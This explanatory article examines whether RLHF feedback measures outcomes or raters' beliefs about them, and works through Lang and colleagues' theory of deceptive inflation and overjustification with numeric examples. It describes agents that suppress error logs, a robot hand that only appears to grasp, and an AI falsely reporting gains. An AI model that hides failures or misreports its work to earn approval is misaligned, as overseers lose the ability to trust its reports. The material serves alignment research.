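# Whether human feedback rates outcomes or the rater's picture of them

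## What raters are asked to judge and what reaches them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements. A person, called the rater, compares two things a system has produced or done and picks the better one. Training then pushes the system toward whatever raters tend to pick. Developers use the method on chatbots, image generators and agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands on a computer. Developers want raters to judge the outcome, meaning what the system actually produced or brought about, but raters can only judge what they believe the outcome to be. Researchers disagree about how much these beliefs differ from the actual outcomes and how much the difference matters for training.

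In an early case from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human feedback to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Raters watched the hand on video. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Raters sometimes believed that the hand held the ball and rated it well, according to Lang and Forré's *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). The two positions look much the same from a single camera, and training reinforced whatever raters approved. OpenAI then added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

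### How the training works

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure behind the robot work. A rater sees two video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. Two outputs or behaviours shown together in this way are called a preference pair. The paid raters took three to five seconds per pair on average. A neural network called the reward model learns to score clips so that the ones people chose tend to score higher. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to behave in ways that score well.

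Training an agent with a reward model is attractive because it needs little human feedback. In OpenAI's experiments, raters saw less than 1% of what the agents did. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 judgements and less than an hour of a rater's time, while the agent gained about 70 hours of experience. For nearly all of those 70 hours, the agent learned from the reward model's prediction of what a rater would prefer, so a mistake that raters make consistently can affect the rest of the training.

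*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the pipeline for language models, which has an extra stage at the start. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers written by people. They then collect preference pairs, fit a reward model, and train the language model (the "policy") to produce answers with high predicted reward. A penalty keeps the policy close to where it started, because a policy that drifts too far may exploit flaws in the reward model. Some newer methods train directly on the pairs without a separate reward model, but they rely on the same assumptions about how people choose.

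Liu and colleagues use a running example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who South Africa's president is. One answer is only "Jacob Zuma". The other is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions change and the latest sources are worth checking. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was correct. But the stored label would be the same whether the rater knew the fact or just liked the fuller, more careful-sounding reply.

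To get from choices to numbers, the reward model needs a theory of how choices arise. The standard one is this rule:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β(G(A) − G(B)))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. G(A) is the value of A, which for an agent is the total reward over its trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in carrying out a task. β measures how reliably the rater picks the more valuable option. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the chance of picking the better option approaches 100%. If A is worth one unit more than B, a rater with β = 1 picks A about 73% of the time and a rater with β = 3 about 95% of the time. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) report in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that researchers often leave β at 1 without much thought. They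 found that setting it too high seriously harms learning because the learner then puts too much trust in mistaken choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is far better.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a useful result from earlier work, which is that the sigmoid in this rule can be inverted. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time, then β(G(A) − G(B)) must be about 1. With enough choices over enough pairs, one can recover G for everything, up to a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. This works even when raters are inconsistent, and the size of their inconsistency provides information about G.

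This calculation depends on G being the value of the outcome. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) says that standard approaches assume people choose "based only on what actually happened in the trajectories". In the robot hand example, raters chose based on what seemed to have happened, so using the same calculation to infer value from their choices would rate hovering in front of the ball as valuable.

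### From outcome to recorded choice

Four things lie between the system's work and the training data, and something can go wrong at each step. The first is the outcome. The second is the observation, the part or rendering of the outcome that the interface shows the rater. The third is the rater's picture, meaning what the rater believes the outcome to be, which the rater forms from the observation with the help of expectation, selective attention and memory. The fourth is the recorded choice.

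A rater judging an agent's work may not see everything that happened. In an example that Lang and colleagues constructed, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers on a user's computer. The rater compares two trajectories, and the installation runs into an error in both. In one, the assistant has redirected error messages to a place where the computer discards them. The rater sees only a log of each trajectory, and the log without an error looks better. This is called partial observability, meaning that what the rater sees does not determine what happened. It also occurs in everyday use, as when ChatGPT users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to an answer without having read the web pages that the model used.

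With images, raters can usually see the whole outcome but may still misperceive it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that Midjourney and most other popular image generators offer several pictures at once, and that the companies use people's selections for further training. Suppose someone asks for a table laid for six, and the most attractive picture has five places. Glancing over four small pictures, they may take in "a laid table" and assume, without realizing it, that the sixth place is there. Sometimes the rater lacks the competence to judge the outcome, however closely they look. Lang and Forré give the example of a mathematical proof shown in full to a person who cannot tell whether it is correct.

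The step from the rater's picture to the recorded choice can also fail, most plainly with text. Lambert shows two ChatGPT answers, offered to a user for comparison, that are very close in content. A user could read both accurately and have almost no reason to prefer either, yet a click on one would still look like a preference. A finer scale does not always preserve this information. An early Anthropic interface let raters mark how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced the result to a binary signal for the reward model, so weak and strong preferences became the same label. The label is also only relative, so the "chosen" answer may be wrong, just less wrong than the other.

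Raters also draw on beliefs about things the clip doesn't show. Dandekar and colleagues describe a choice between two drives, a short one along a cliff edge and a long one well away from it. Both clips end safely. Whether the short drive seems better depends on how well the rater expects the car to drive next time. In an experiment, the researchers found that changing human raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences.

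### Four things that look like a wrong label

A developer who finds a preference pair in which the rater picked the worse answer cannot tell why from the label alone. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labelling and interviewed ten researchers who had done such work. They argue that problems which look identical in the finished data have different sources and need different repairs. For example, managers who treat every disagreement as carelessness end up rejecting (and not paying) large numbers of workers, which does not help if the material was impossible to judge. Four explanations matter most for preference data.

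One problem is that raters may not see enough to settle the question, so even a perfectly careful rater would have to guess. Harvey and colleagues call this impossibility and recommend changing or removing the material instead of retraining the raters.

In a constructive error, the rater had the information but formed a wrong picture of the outcome by adding, smoothing over or omitting details. Some of Harvey's interviewees described something similar in ordinary labelling, where people judged the sentiment of a text from keywords without reading it closely. Constructive errors and missing information often occur together. In the installation example, the log lacks the error message, and an optimistic reader takes its absence to mean that the driver works.

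Random noise covers misclicks, lapses and coin tosses, which are as likely to favour one option as the other. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise more broadly, as any unwanted variation that obscures the true label, which would include constructive errors. The narrower sense is more useful here because only errors with no consistent direction cancel out.

The last possibility is that the rater saw everything correctly and wanted something else. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. They found opposed preferences in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. In one pair, which answered a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one answer ran to 356 words and the other to 53. Someone who prefers the short one has made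 no mistake. Zhang and colleagues trace over 75% of the disagreements to matters like length, complexity or a vague request, and conclude that most come from individual taste. But they reached that figure by reading the pairs, not by asking the raters. A disagreement filed under length could involve one person who enjoys long answers and another who takes length as a sign that the writer checked the facts, and the second is closer to a constructive error.

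If A looks better than it is by some amount b(A), raters respond to G(A) + b(A), and under the standard rule the reward model learns G + b. Collecting ten times as many votes gives a more precise estimate of G + b but does not separate G from b. Undirected noise, by contrast, lowers β, and more votes make up for it.

Raters can agree and still be wrong, because everyone who watches the robot hand through the same camera is open to the same mistake. Harvey and colleagues make the general point that people may agree while sharing a flawed assumption. Agreement also often goes unreported. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review that found most of the major RLHF papers gave no agreement statistics in their methods sections. Telling the four explanations apart requires changing the conditions of judgement. A second camera angle supplies missing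 information. An instruction to count the places at the table may correct a constructive error without changing what raters see. Repeated judgements average out noise. A difference in values should remain after all three changes.

### Three views of what a vote measures

Much of the field assumes that feedback measures outcomes, with noise that averages out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains the choice rule by saying that every option has a true utility, which the person perceives with random noise added. People who hold this view know that raters err. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. To check the votes, graduate students compared answers after carefully fact-checking them with a search engine. Visitors' votes matched the students' in 73% to 83% of cases, while the students matched each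 other in 79% to 90%. The paper attributes the gap mostly to visitors' mistakes and overlooked factual errors, and considers the votes decent data.

Experiments with artificial noise encourage the same confidence. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in part of the data. The reward models made less confident predictions but still performed well with a good deal of swapping. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise altered 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the same scaling trend appeared a little less cleanly. The paper attributes this to needing more samples "for the noise to average out". The errors in both experiments were random by design. Ghosal and colleagues go further and argue that fitting β to the person handles many systematic biases well enough.

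On a rival view, feedback measures the rater's picture of the outcome. Lang and colleagues keep the choice rule but replace the outcome's value with the value the rater expects from what they have seen, and they prove that ordinary training then optimises how good the behaviour looks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) likewise lists the assumption that raters recognise good performance among RLHF's strong assumptions. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) treats a public vote of "both are bad" as a record that neither answer, "as the voter perceived it", met that voter's standard. Feedback is still informative on this view. Lang and Forré point out that if a rater approves of the robot hand, and we know the rater believes it is holding the ball, then we have learned that grasping is good, so the approval should be credited to the behaviour the rater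 had in mind.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, take the more radical position that for many items people have no settled preference until someone asks. They draw on sixty years of survey research and psychology. In a 1964 study of public opinion, many people who answered the same political question months apart gave what amounted to random answers. People also choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than the equivalent "10% mortality rate". Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever the question makes prominent, and sometimes answer without any preference, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a "preference construction problem" after an experiment in which 91% of secretly swapped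 choices went unnoticed. Ghafouri and colleagues accept the standard picture where one answer is clearly better, and expect it to fail mainly on abstract or value-laden questions, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral.

These positions lead to different advice. If errors average out, a developer should pay for more ratings. If ratings depend on the rater's picture of the outcome, the money is better spent on improving what raters see and how they examine it, or on working out what they believed. If raters had no preference before they were asked, a better view of the outcome will not give them one, and the developer should ask the same person again in different words before training on the answer.

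## Formal models of feedback that follows the rater's belief

If raters respond to their picture of the outcome, someone who knew how they form that picture could predict what training on their votes will produce. Lang and colleagues do this for an agent whose raters see only part of its work. They add to the standard choice rule a description of what the rater sees and what the rater concludes from it.

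### From the rater's belief to the trained behaviour

An observation function O maps the agent's trajectory s to what the rater sees, O(s), for instance by keeping only the lines that end up in a log file. Lang and colleagues mostly assume that O is deterministic, so the same trajectory always produces the same observation. Many different trajectories can still produce the same log.

On seeing an observation o, the rater forms a belief B(s|o), which is a probability for each trajectory s that might lie behind it. The probabilities must add up to 1, but the model places no other limit on them, so the rater may reason well or badly. The rater then values the observation at the average value of those trajectories, weighted by how likely each one seems:

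(BG)(o) = Σ B(s|o) × G(s), summed over all trajectories s

For example, a rater who gives a log an 80% chance of coming from work worth 10 and a 20% chance of coming from work worth −5 values it at 7. The choice rule is the usual one, with this estimate in place of the true value:

P(o preferred to o′) = sigmoid(β((BG)(o) − (BG)(o′)))

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on these votes while assuming that raters saw everything. Inverting the sigmoid gives the difference between two of the rater's estimates, (BG)(O(s)) − (BG)(O(s′)), and the developer mistakes it for a difference between two true values. Doing this for every s against one fixed s′ yields the following function, up to a constant:

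G_obs(s) = (BG)(O(s))

Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) whose trajectories have the highest average G_obs. Lang and colleagues call this average J_obs and the average true value J. J_obs is how good the agent's work looks, on average, to a person who has these beliefs and sees only these observations. The developer gets no warning, because the reward model fits the votes perfectly. The bias b, which extra votes cannot remove, equals G_obs − G. Lang and colleagues show that the same problem affects direct preference optimization, a newer method that uses no reward model.

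### Two ways to look better

Lang and colleagues define a rater's overestimation error on a trajectory as max(0, G_obs − G) and the underestimation error as max(0, G − G_obs), and they average each over the trajectories that a policy produces. An agent can look better to the rater without doing the task any better, either by increasing overestimation or by reducing underestimation.

To tell when this is harmful, they compare the trained policy with an ideal policy, which is best by the true measure J. The trained policy shows "deceptive inflation" if raters overestimate it more than they do the ideal policy and its J_obs is higher. It shows "overjustification" if raters underestimate it less than they do the ideal policy but its J is lower, which means it has reduced their underestimation by doing the task less well.

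Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, explained deceptive inflation and overjustification with a childhood example in an interview by Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who would rather play is told to clean the house. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see the cleaning. The detour slows the work and disturbs the parents, who are trying to watch television.

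The paper's main theorem assumes deterministic observations. It compares a trained policy that maximises J_obs but not J with an ideal policy that maximises J but not J_obs. Relative to the ideal policy, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof takes a few lines. For every trajectory, overestimation minus underestimation equals G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

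average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J

The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the ideal policy, so the right-hand side is larger for it. The left-hand side must be larger too, which means that overestimation has risen or underestimation has fallen. If overestimation has risen, the trained policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because its J_obs is also higher. If underestimation has fallen, it meets the definition of overjustification, because its J is also lower.

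This argument works for any belief B, so it covers constructive errors as well as missing information. The proof still holds when a rater looks at a table with five places and believes it is laid for six, even though the picture rules that out. But the theorem doesn't show how much value is lost, which could be very little. The trained policy also doesn't have to look better than it is. In one of the paper's examples, training selects an option that raters underrate, because they underrate the best option even more. They can't tell the best option apart from a disastrous one.

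Emmons told Filan that the definition of "deceptive" deliberately ignores what goes on inside the agent. It applies if trial and error leads to behaviour that gives people false beliefs and earns approval for it, whether or not the agent models anyone's mind. Filan pointed out that whether a policy counts as deceptive therefore depends partly on how bad the rater is at forming beliefs. A policy could also count as deceptive merely because the ideal policy would have told people more along the way. Emmons agreed that other comparison policies might be sensible, but believed the theorem would fail for an arbitrary one.

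Filan also questioned whether overjustification is always bad, since a developer who is worried about an agent might give up some performance to stay informed. One answer is that G should include the value of being informed, so if a developer really wants the long log, producing it is part of the task.

### A hidden error, with numbers

Lang and colleagues' installation example shows how suspicious a rater must be to stop an agent from hiding its errors. The agent first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. A working CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages during the attempt, and a failure hidden this way subtracts a further r, because people dislike concealment. To the rater, a log that mentions only the drivers means either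 that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. Let h be the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure on seeing such a log.

| What the agent did | True value | What the log contains | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed drivers, then stopped | 1 | Drivers installed | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| Installed drivers and CUDA | 11 | Both installed | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | −4 | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 |
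| CUDA failed, error hidden | −4 − r | Drivers installed | 1 − h(5 + r) |

Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time and r = 1. An open attempt is then worth 3.5 on average, an attempt with errors suppressed is worth 3, and stopping after the drivers is worth 1, so the agent should try openly.

A rater who thinks a drivers-only log is as likely as not to hide a failure (h = 0.5) values that log at −2, which is still better than the −4 for a visible error. To this rater, the attempt with errors suppressed looks worth 4.5 on average, and the open attempt looks worth its true 3.5. Training therefore selects suppression, even though the rater is far from gullible.

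If p is the chance that the installation works, suppression looks better than openness by (1 − p)(5 − h(5 + r)). This is positive whenever

h < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, hiding benefits the agent unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a missing CUDA line means a hidden failure. This threshold falls as the rater minds concealment more, to 50% at r = 5 and 10% at r = 45. It does not depend on the chance of success. Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated rater's choices at many values of h and r, and the agents' behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

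### When the rater is too suspicious

More suspicion solves the problem above but creates others, including overjustification. For example, suppose the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time. The agent should now stop after the drivers, because an open attempt is worth −2.5 on average. But a rater with h = 0.9 sees the drivers-only log, assumes a hidden failure, and values it at −4.4. Training then selects the open attempt, because the rater prefers a visible failure to a suspected hidden one.

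No level of suspicion produces the right behaviour when success is this unlikely. A suppressed attempt that fails leaves the same log as stopping, and one that succeeds leaves a much better log. Suppression therefore looks better than stopping whenever it has any chance of success.

The paper's other example has the same difficulty. An agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation is silent. A "verbose" setting also reports success, but the extra text, which the rater would rather not see, subtracts r = 1. NumPy adds 5 if it works, a failed attempt subtracts 1, and half of all attempts work. Compared with stopping after Python, a quiet attempt adds 2 on average and a verbose one adds 1.5, so the quiet attempt is best.

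A silent log can mean that the agent installed NumPy or that it never tried. A rater who thinks success is 90% likely values the silent log at 4.5, so training selects an agent that stops after installing Python and still gets credit for NumPy. If the rater thinks success is only 10% likely, the value falls to 0.5, and the agent scores higher by using the verbose log to prove its work. Training switches between these two behaviours when the rater's estimate is 30%. It never selects the quiet attempt, whatever the rater believes, because stopping produces the same silent log without risking a visible error. Telling raters to be more or less trusting therefore only replaces one failure with the other. Adding a short line to the log when installation succeeds would help, because raters could then distinguish the two cases.

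Raters can't always fix such problems by voting differently. Lang and colleagues describe a choice among three actions in which the best one loses under any consistent way of voting. The best action usually leads to a good result but occasionally to a visibly different one. The second reliably leads to a worse result that looks just like the good one, and the third leads to the visibly different result. Training selects the second action if raters approve of the good result's appearance, and the third if they disapprove of it.

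### Recovering the true value when beliefs are known

In these examples the developer wrongly assumes that raters see everything. Lang and colleagues also ask what a developer who knew B exactly could learn. The votes determine BG, the value of each observation to the rater, up to a constant. The developer would then have to recover G from BG.

B is a table of probabilities with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. In the CUDA example, it has five rows for the possible logs and eight columns for the possible trajectories. Suppose the value function changes from G to G + G′. If the rater's average of G′ is zero for every observation, then BG′ = 0 and raters would vote exactly as before. The set of all such G′ is the kernel of B, written ker B.

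Not every change in the kernel is possible. The value of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards for the states it passes through, and the same states occur in many trajectories, so changing one trajectory's value usually changes others too. Let Γ be the operation that adds up these rewards. The value functions it can produce form its image, im Γ. What the votes leave open is the overlap of the two sets:

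ker B ∩ im Γ

Lang and colleagues call this the ambiguity. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the votes determine G up to a constant, just as they do when raters see everything.

The NumPy example has no ambiguity. From other logs, the developer knows the penalty for a failed attempt and the value of Python alone, and therefore the value of stopping after Python. Suppose the rater values a silent log at 4.5 more than stopping after Python, and the developer knows this rater believes a silent log is 90% likely to mean success. The developer can then work out that NumPy is worth 4.5/0.9 = 5, which is correct.

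The votes in the CUDA example are ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. They determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the rater thinks both are equally likely, the votes fit the true values of 10 and 10, but they fit equally well if success is worth 110 with suppression and −90 without it. A learner that adopted the second pair of values would suppress errors, and more votes of the same kind would never correct it.

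Lang and colleagues tested the repair on both examples with a simulated rater and r = 1. They compared ordinary RLHF with a "belief-aware" learner that knew B.

| Setting | Best behaviour | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, h = 0.5 | Attempt openly | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, h = 0.9 | Stop after drivers | Attempts openly | Stops after drivers |
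| NumPy, 50% chance of success, trusting rater (90%) | Install quietly | Stops after Python | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, sceptical rater (10%) | Install quietly | Installs verbosely | Installs quietly |

The belief-aware learner found the best behaviour in three of the four settings, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. The learner's one failure, in a CUDA setting, comes from the ambiguity between the two kinds of success. The other CUDA setting has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result there to luck. The theory guarantees only the two NumPy results, which the learner achieved under ideal conditions, with the simulated rater's exact choice probabilities and the correct B.

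Knowing B can lead a learner to a worse choice than ordinary RLHF would make. In another of the paper's examples, two inferior options look alike and a better one looks different. Ordinary RLHF picks the better option. A belief-aware learner may instead assign a huge value to one inferior option and a very low value to the other, which fits the votes equally well, and then pick the one it overvalued. Lang and colleagues leave open how a learner should choose among value functions that fit the votes, and how it could act cautiously when several do.

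### Beliefs about features

People probably don't assign probabilities to whole trajectories, and a developer could hardly write such probabilities down. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, which are properties that matter to the rater, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a security vulnerability. Each trajectory ξ has a list of true feature strengths, λ(ξ). Each observation o has a list of strengths that the rater believes to be present, ε(o). The rater gives each feature a weight, positive or negative, and these weights apply to both lists:

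true value = weights × λ(ξ), added up over the features

value to the rater = weights × ε(o), added up over the features

The true list and the believed list can differ even when the rater sees everything. A rater might read every line of a working block of code and still miss a vulnerability. The true list would then contain "works" and "vulnerable", but the believed list would contain only "works".

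If the rater never notices a vulnerability in any of the code, the feedback contains no information about how much vulnerabilities matter, so it is compatible with a value function that rewards them. Lang and Forré show that adding one block in which the rater notices a vulnerability can solve this problem. If the rater scores working code with no apparent flaws at 3 and working code with an obvious vulnerability at −2, the weight on vulnerabilities must be −5. The developer can then apply this weight to the block that the rater misread and lower its score from 3 to −2, even though the rater never corrected the mistake.

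This is more encouraging than the theorem about J_obs. Raters can misjudge some outputs, as long as they recognise each kind of defect some of the time and someone knows when they missed it. Outside knowledge about what raters value can make up for some of the missing examples. In a small grid world where a hand must press a button, Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears once the developer assumes the rater doesn't care which way round the scene is.

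In practice nobody has a list of a rater's features, so Lang and Forré use a substitute model of the rater that "covers" the true one. This means that for any weights the rater gives the real features, some weights in the substitute assign the same true value to every trajectory and the same apparent value to every observation. If the substitute also leaves no ambiguity, fitting it to the feedback gives the correct value function, even if its features differ from the rater's. However, the substitute has at least as much ambiguity as the true model.

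They suggest building the substitute from the internal activity of a large AI model. Earlier research has found that simple linear formulas can extract many human concepts from such activity. The developer would give the model what the rater saw and fit a linear formula that predicts the rater's score from the model's internal activity. The developer would then give the model the full trajectory and apply the same formula to estimate the trajectory's true value.

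For this to work, the AI model has to make the same mistakes as the rater when it processes what the rater saw. That is plausible if the rater only lacks information, since the model can't see the missing part either. Constructive errors are harder for the model to reproduce. Shown a table with five places, a capable model may well represent five even if the rater pictured a different number, and the formula would then attribute the rater's approval to a table for five. Lang and Forré suggest asking the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and have not tested it.

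### Values in the rater's own concepts

Even the true list of features describes the outcome in the rater's terms. Correcting the rater's mistakes changes the amount of "simplicity" or "scariness" listed, but these are still human concepts. *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth's essay on AI alignment, discusses why this matters.

The essay begins with a case of partial observability. An AI shows a person pictures of several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world has a genocide in an obscure country, which the pictures don't draw attention to. The person ranks that world about level with one that has no genocide, despite strongly preferring the latter, a problem that better pictures could solve.

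More fundamentally, Wentworth claims that human values depend on latent variables, which people infer to make sense of the world and never observe directly. An AI might predict the world very well without using the same variables. Wentworth's extreme example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the outcome corresponds to what this person values.

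Demski's follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, gives a more ordinary example. People talk about depression as if it were a single hidden condition, though many psychologists think it is a group of problems that reinforce each other. In the example, an AI understands all of these problems in detail but has no concept of depression, while the people it serves want to get rid of depression but can't follow the details. The AI could convince them that depression has been cured, which would change their beliefs but not the problems themselves. It could also adopt their cruder model, but then it would lose the advantage of its better understanding.

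A developer using human feedback cannot simply remove the rater's picture of outcomes from the process. The picture contains mistakes the developer wants to correct, but also the concepts that give the rater's preferences meaning. A complete record of an agent's file changes doesn't show which changes matter until someone describes them as "the program works" or "the user's photos are gone".

Wentworth proposes translating between the human's concepts and the AI's as faithfully as possible. Lang and Forré's covering models rely on an exact translation. Demski doubts that a good translation always exists, and would want an AI to recognise when there isn't one instead of using the best available. Demski's alternative is based on how people trust experts. Someone may believe that a psychiatrist judges depression better than they do, without understanding how. Similarly, people should have good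 reason to believe that the AI's estimates track the real condition. An AI that aimed to match people's own estimates would have a reason to fool them, which is the problem with maximising J_obs.

### What the models assume about raters

A limited view alone does not cause these failures. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the rater knows the agent's exact policy, understands how the environment works, and reasons perfectly about probabilities. In the CUDA example with even odds of success, a rater who knew that the agent always suppressed errors would read every drivers-only log as a failure. The rater would then correctly value suppression at 3, below the open attempt's 3.5. Such a rater could estimate the policy's average value correctly without seeing any log. Real raters would have to keep up with a policy that changes throughout training, and Lang and colleagues call the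 assumption unrealistic. Still, the result traces the failures to beliefs that don't match the agent's actual policy.

Both installation examples also simplify what a rater might believe, because their raters consider only explanations that fit the log and never misread a line. The general theory allows misreading, but the numerical thresholds come from this narrower case. Lang and Forré's features are more realistic than probabilities over whole trajectories, but they require the rater's values to add up across features. That excludes a rater who thinks one serious vulnerability makes a program worthless, however elegant it is.

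Lang and colleagues leave out what the agent tells the rater, because observations in their model depend only on the state of the environment. They mention but set aside cases such as an AI that manages someone's money and falsely tells that person their investments are growing. Many agents write summaries of their own work, so the omission is substantial, and the model's results for them are probably too optimistic.

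The theorem also compares policies that training has fully optimised with unlimited votes. Real training stops well short of that, so experiments are needed to show whether models actually learn to look better than they are.

The biggest gap is that neither paper measures B in real people. Lang and colleagues prove that, where there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values. How small they must be depends on the case. In the NumPy example, the sceptical rater gives a silent log a 10% chance of meaning success and so values it at 0.5 more than stopping after Python. A developer who thinks the chance is 20% will conclude that NumPy is worth 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, when it is really worth 5. The verbose installation, which the rater can see clearly, is worth 4, so the belief-aware learner would go back to producing unwanted long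 logs.

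## Laboratory experiments on seeing and remembering

For more than a century, psychologists have studied how people form beliefs about what is in front of them. In a laboratory, the experimenter builds the scene and so can compare what people report with what was there. None of the experiments below tested feedback on AI, and most used simple pictures or short films, but they show what sorts of mistakes attentive people make.

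### Perception as inference

In the 1860s, the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that seeing depends on unconscious inference. The light that reaches the eye fits many different scenes, and the visual system settles on one that would plausibly have produced it. A century later, the British psychologist Richard Gregory compared perceptions to scientific hypotheses, which go beyond the data and can turn out wrong. Modern versions of the idea use Bayes' rule:

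posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The prior is how probable a scene was before the person looked. The likelihood is how probable the sensory evidence would be if that scene were there. The posterior is how probable the scene is after the person has looked. It equals the prior times the likelihood, scaled so that the posteriors of all candidate scenes add up to 1.

The picture of a table for six has only five places. Suppose a rater is 95% sure before looking that there will be six, and a quick glance gives an impression that is twice as likely with five places as with six. The prior favours six by 19 to 1 and the glance reduces this to 9.5 to 1, so the rater ends up about 90% sure of a place that isn't there. The rater has reasoned correctly from weak evidence but still made a constructive error. If the rater instead counts carefully and gets evidence that favours five by 100 to 1, confidence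 in six falls to about 16%.

Predictive processing is a more recent theory of how the brain might make such inferences. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects the prediction when the input doesn't match. Where no input arrives, the prediction isn't corrected.

The American psychologist James Gibson rejected the idea that perception needs inference. He argued that light is ambiguous only for a motionless eye looking at an artificial display. People normally move around, and they can perceive the layout of their surroundings directly from how the light changes as they move. On this view, many illusions result from the poor displays that psychologists use. But raters often can't move around what they are judging. The people who judged the robot hand, for instance, couldn't step sideways to check its grip. Gibson's objection therefore applies less to raters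 than to people in everyday life, and it supports giving raters views that they can move around in.

### Filling in

Each eye has a blind spot, a patch without light receptors where the optic nerve leaves the retina. *Understanding human perception by human-made illusions* describes a simple way to find it. With the left eye closed, the viewer looks with the right eye at an X about 40 centimetres away and moves their head slightly until a black disc to the right of the X disappears. The visual system fills the gap with a guess based on the surroundings, so people don't see a hole where the disc was, and a pattern of lines seems to run straight through it.

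*Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones* (Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people trust this guess less than what they really see. In the first experiment, 24 participants saw two striped discs, one on each side of the point they were looking at, and chose the one with unbroken stripes. In some trials, one disc had a small patch in the middle with stripes at right angles to the rest. Special glasses showed each disc to only one eye, which let the researchers place the middle of a disc in that eye's blind spot. A patch there was invisible, so the disc looked unbroken.

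When participants could see a patch, they chose correctly 98.8% of the time. In the crucial trials, both discs looked unbroken, but one had its middle in the blind spot. Only that disc could be hiding a patch, so the other was the safer choice. Participants showed a preference of about 15% for the blind-spot disc, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the safer disc or neither.

Four more experiments ruled out simpler explanations. When asked to find the disc with the patch, participants tended to choose the disc outside the blind spot, so they weren't just favouring one position. Their preference for discs elsewhere on the same side of the visual field was much weaker. They also hadn't merely learned that patches never appear in the blind spot, because their preference for discs there was stronger than for discs at a second location where they had never seen a patch either.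 Ehinger and colleagues suggest that filled-in content may seem more credible because no incoming signal conflicts with it, as predictive processing would imply, but they call this explanation vague and speculative.

Later work supports the effect but also limits it. In dim light, people have a similar gap in their vision at the centre of their gaze, and *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision* reports that they are overconfident about what they see there too. But *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* found that people have little confidence in their completions when one object partly hides another, possibly because they can see the obstacle and so know that something is missing. If the same holds for records of an agent's work, a summary that leaves out twelve steps without marking the gap would mislead raters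 more than one that marks it.

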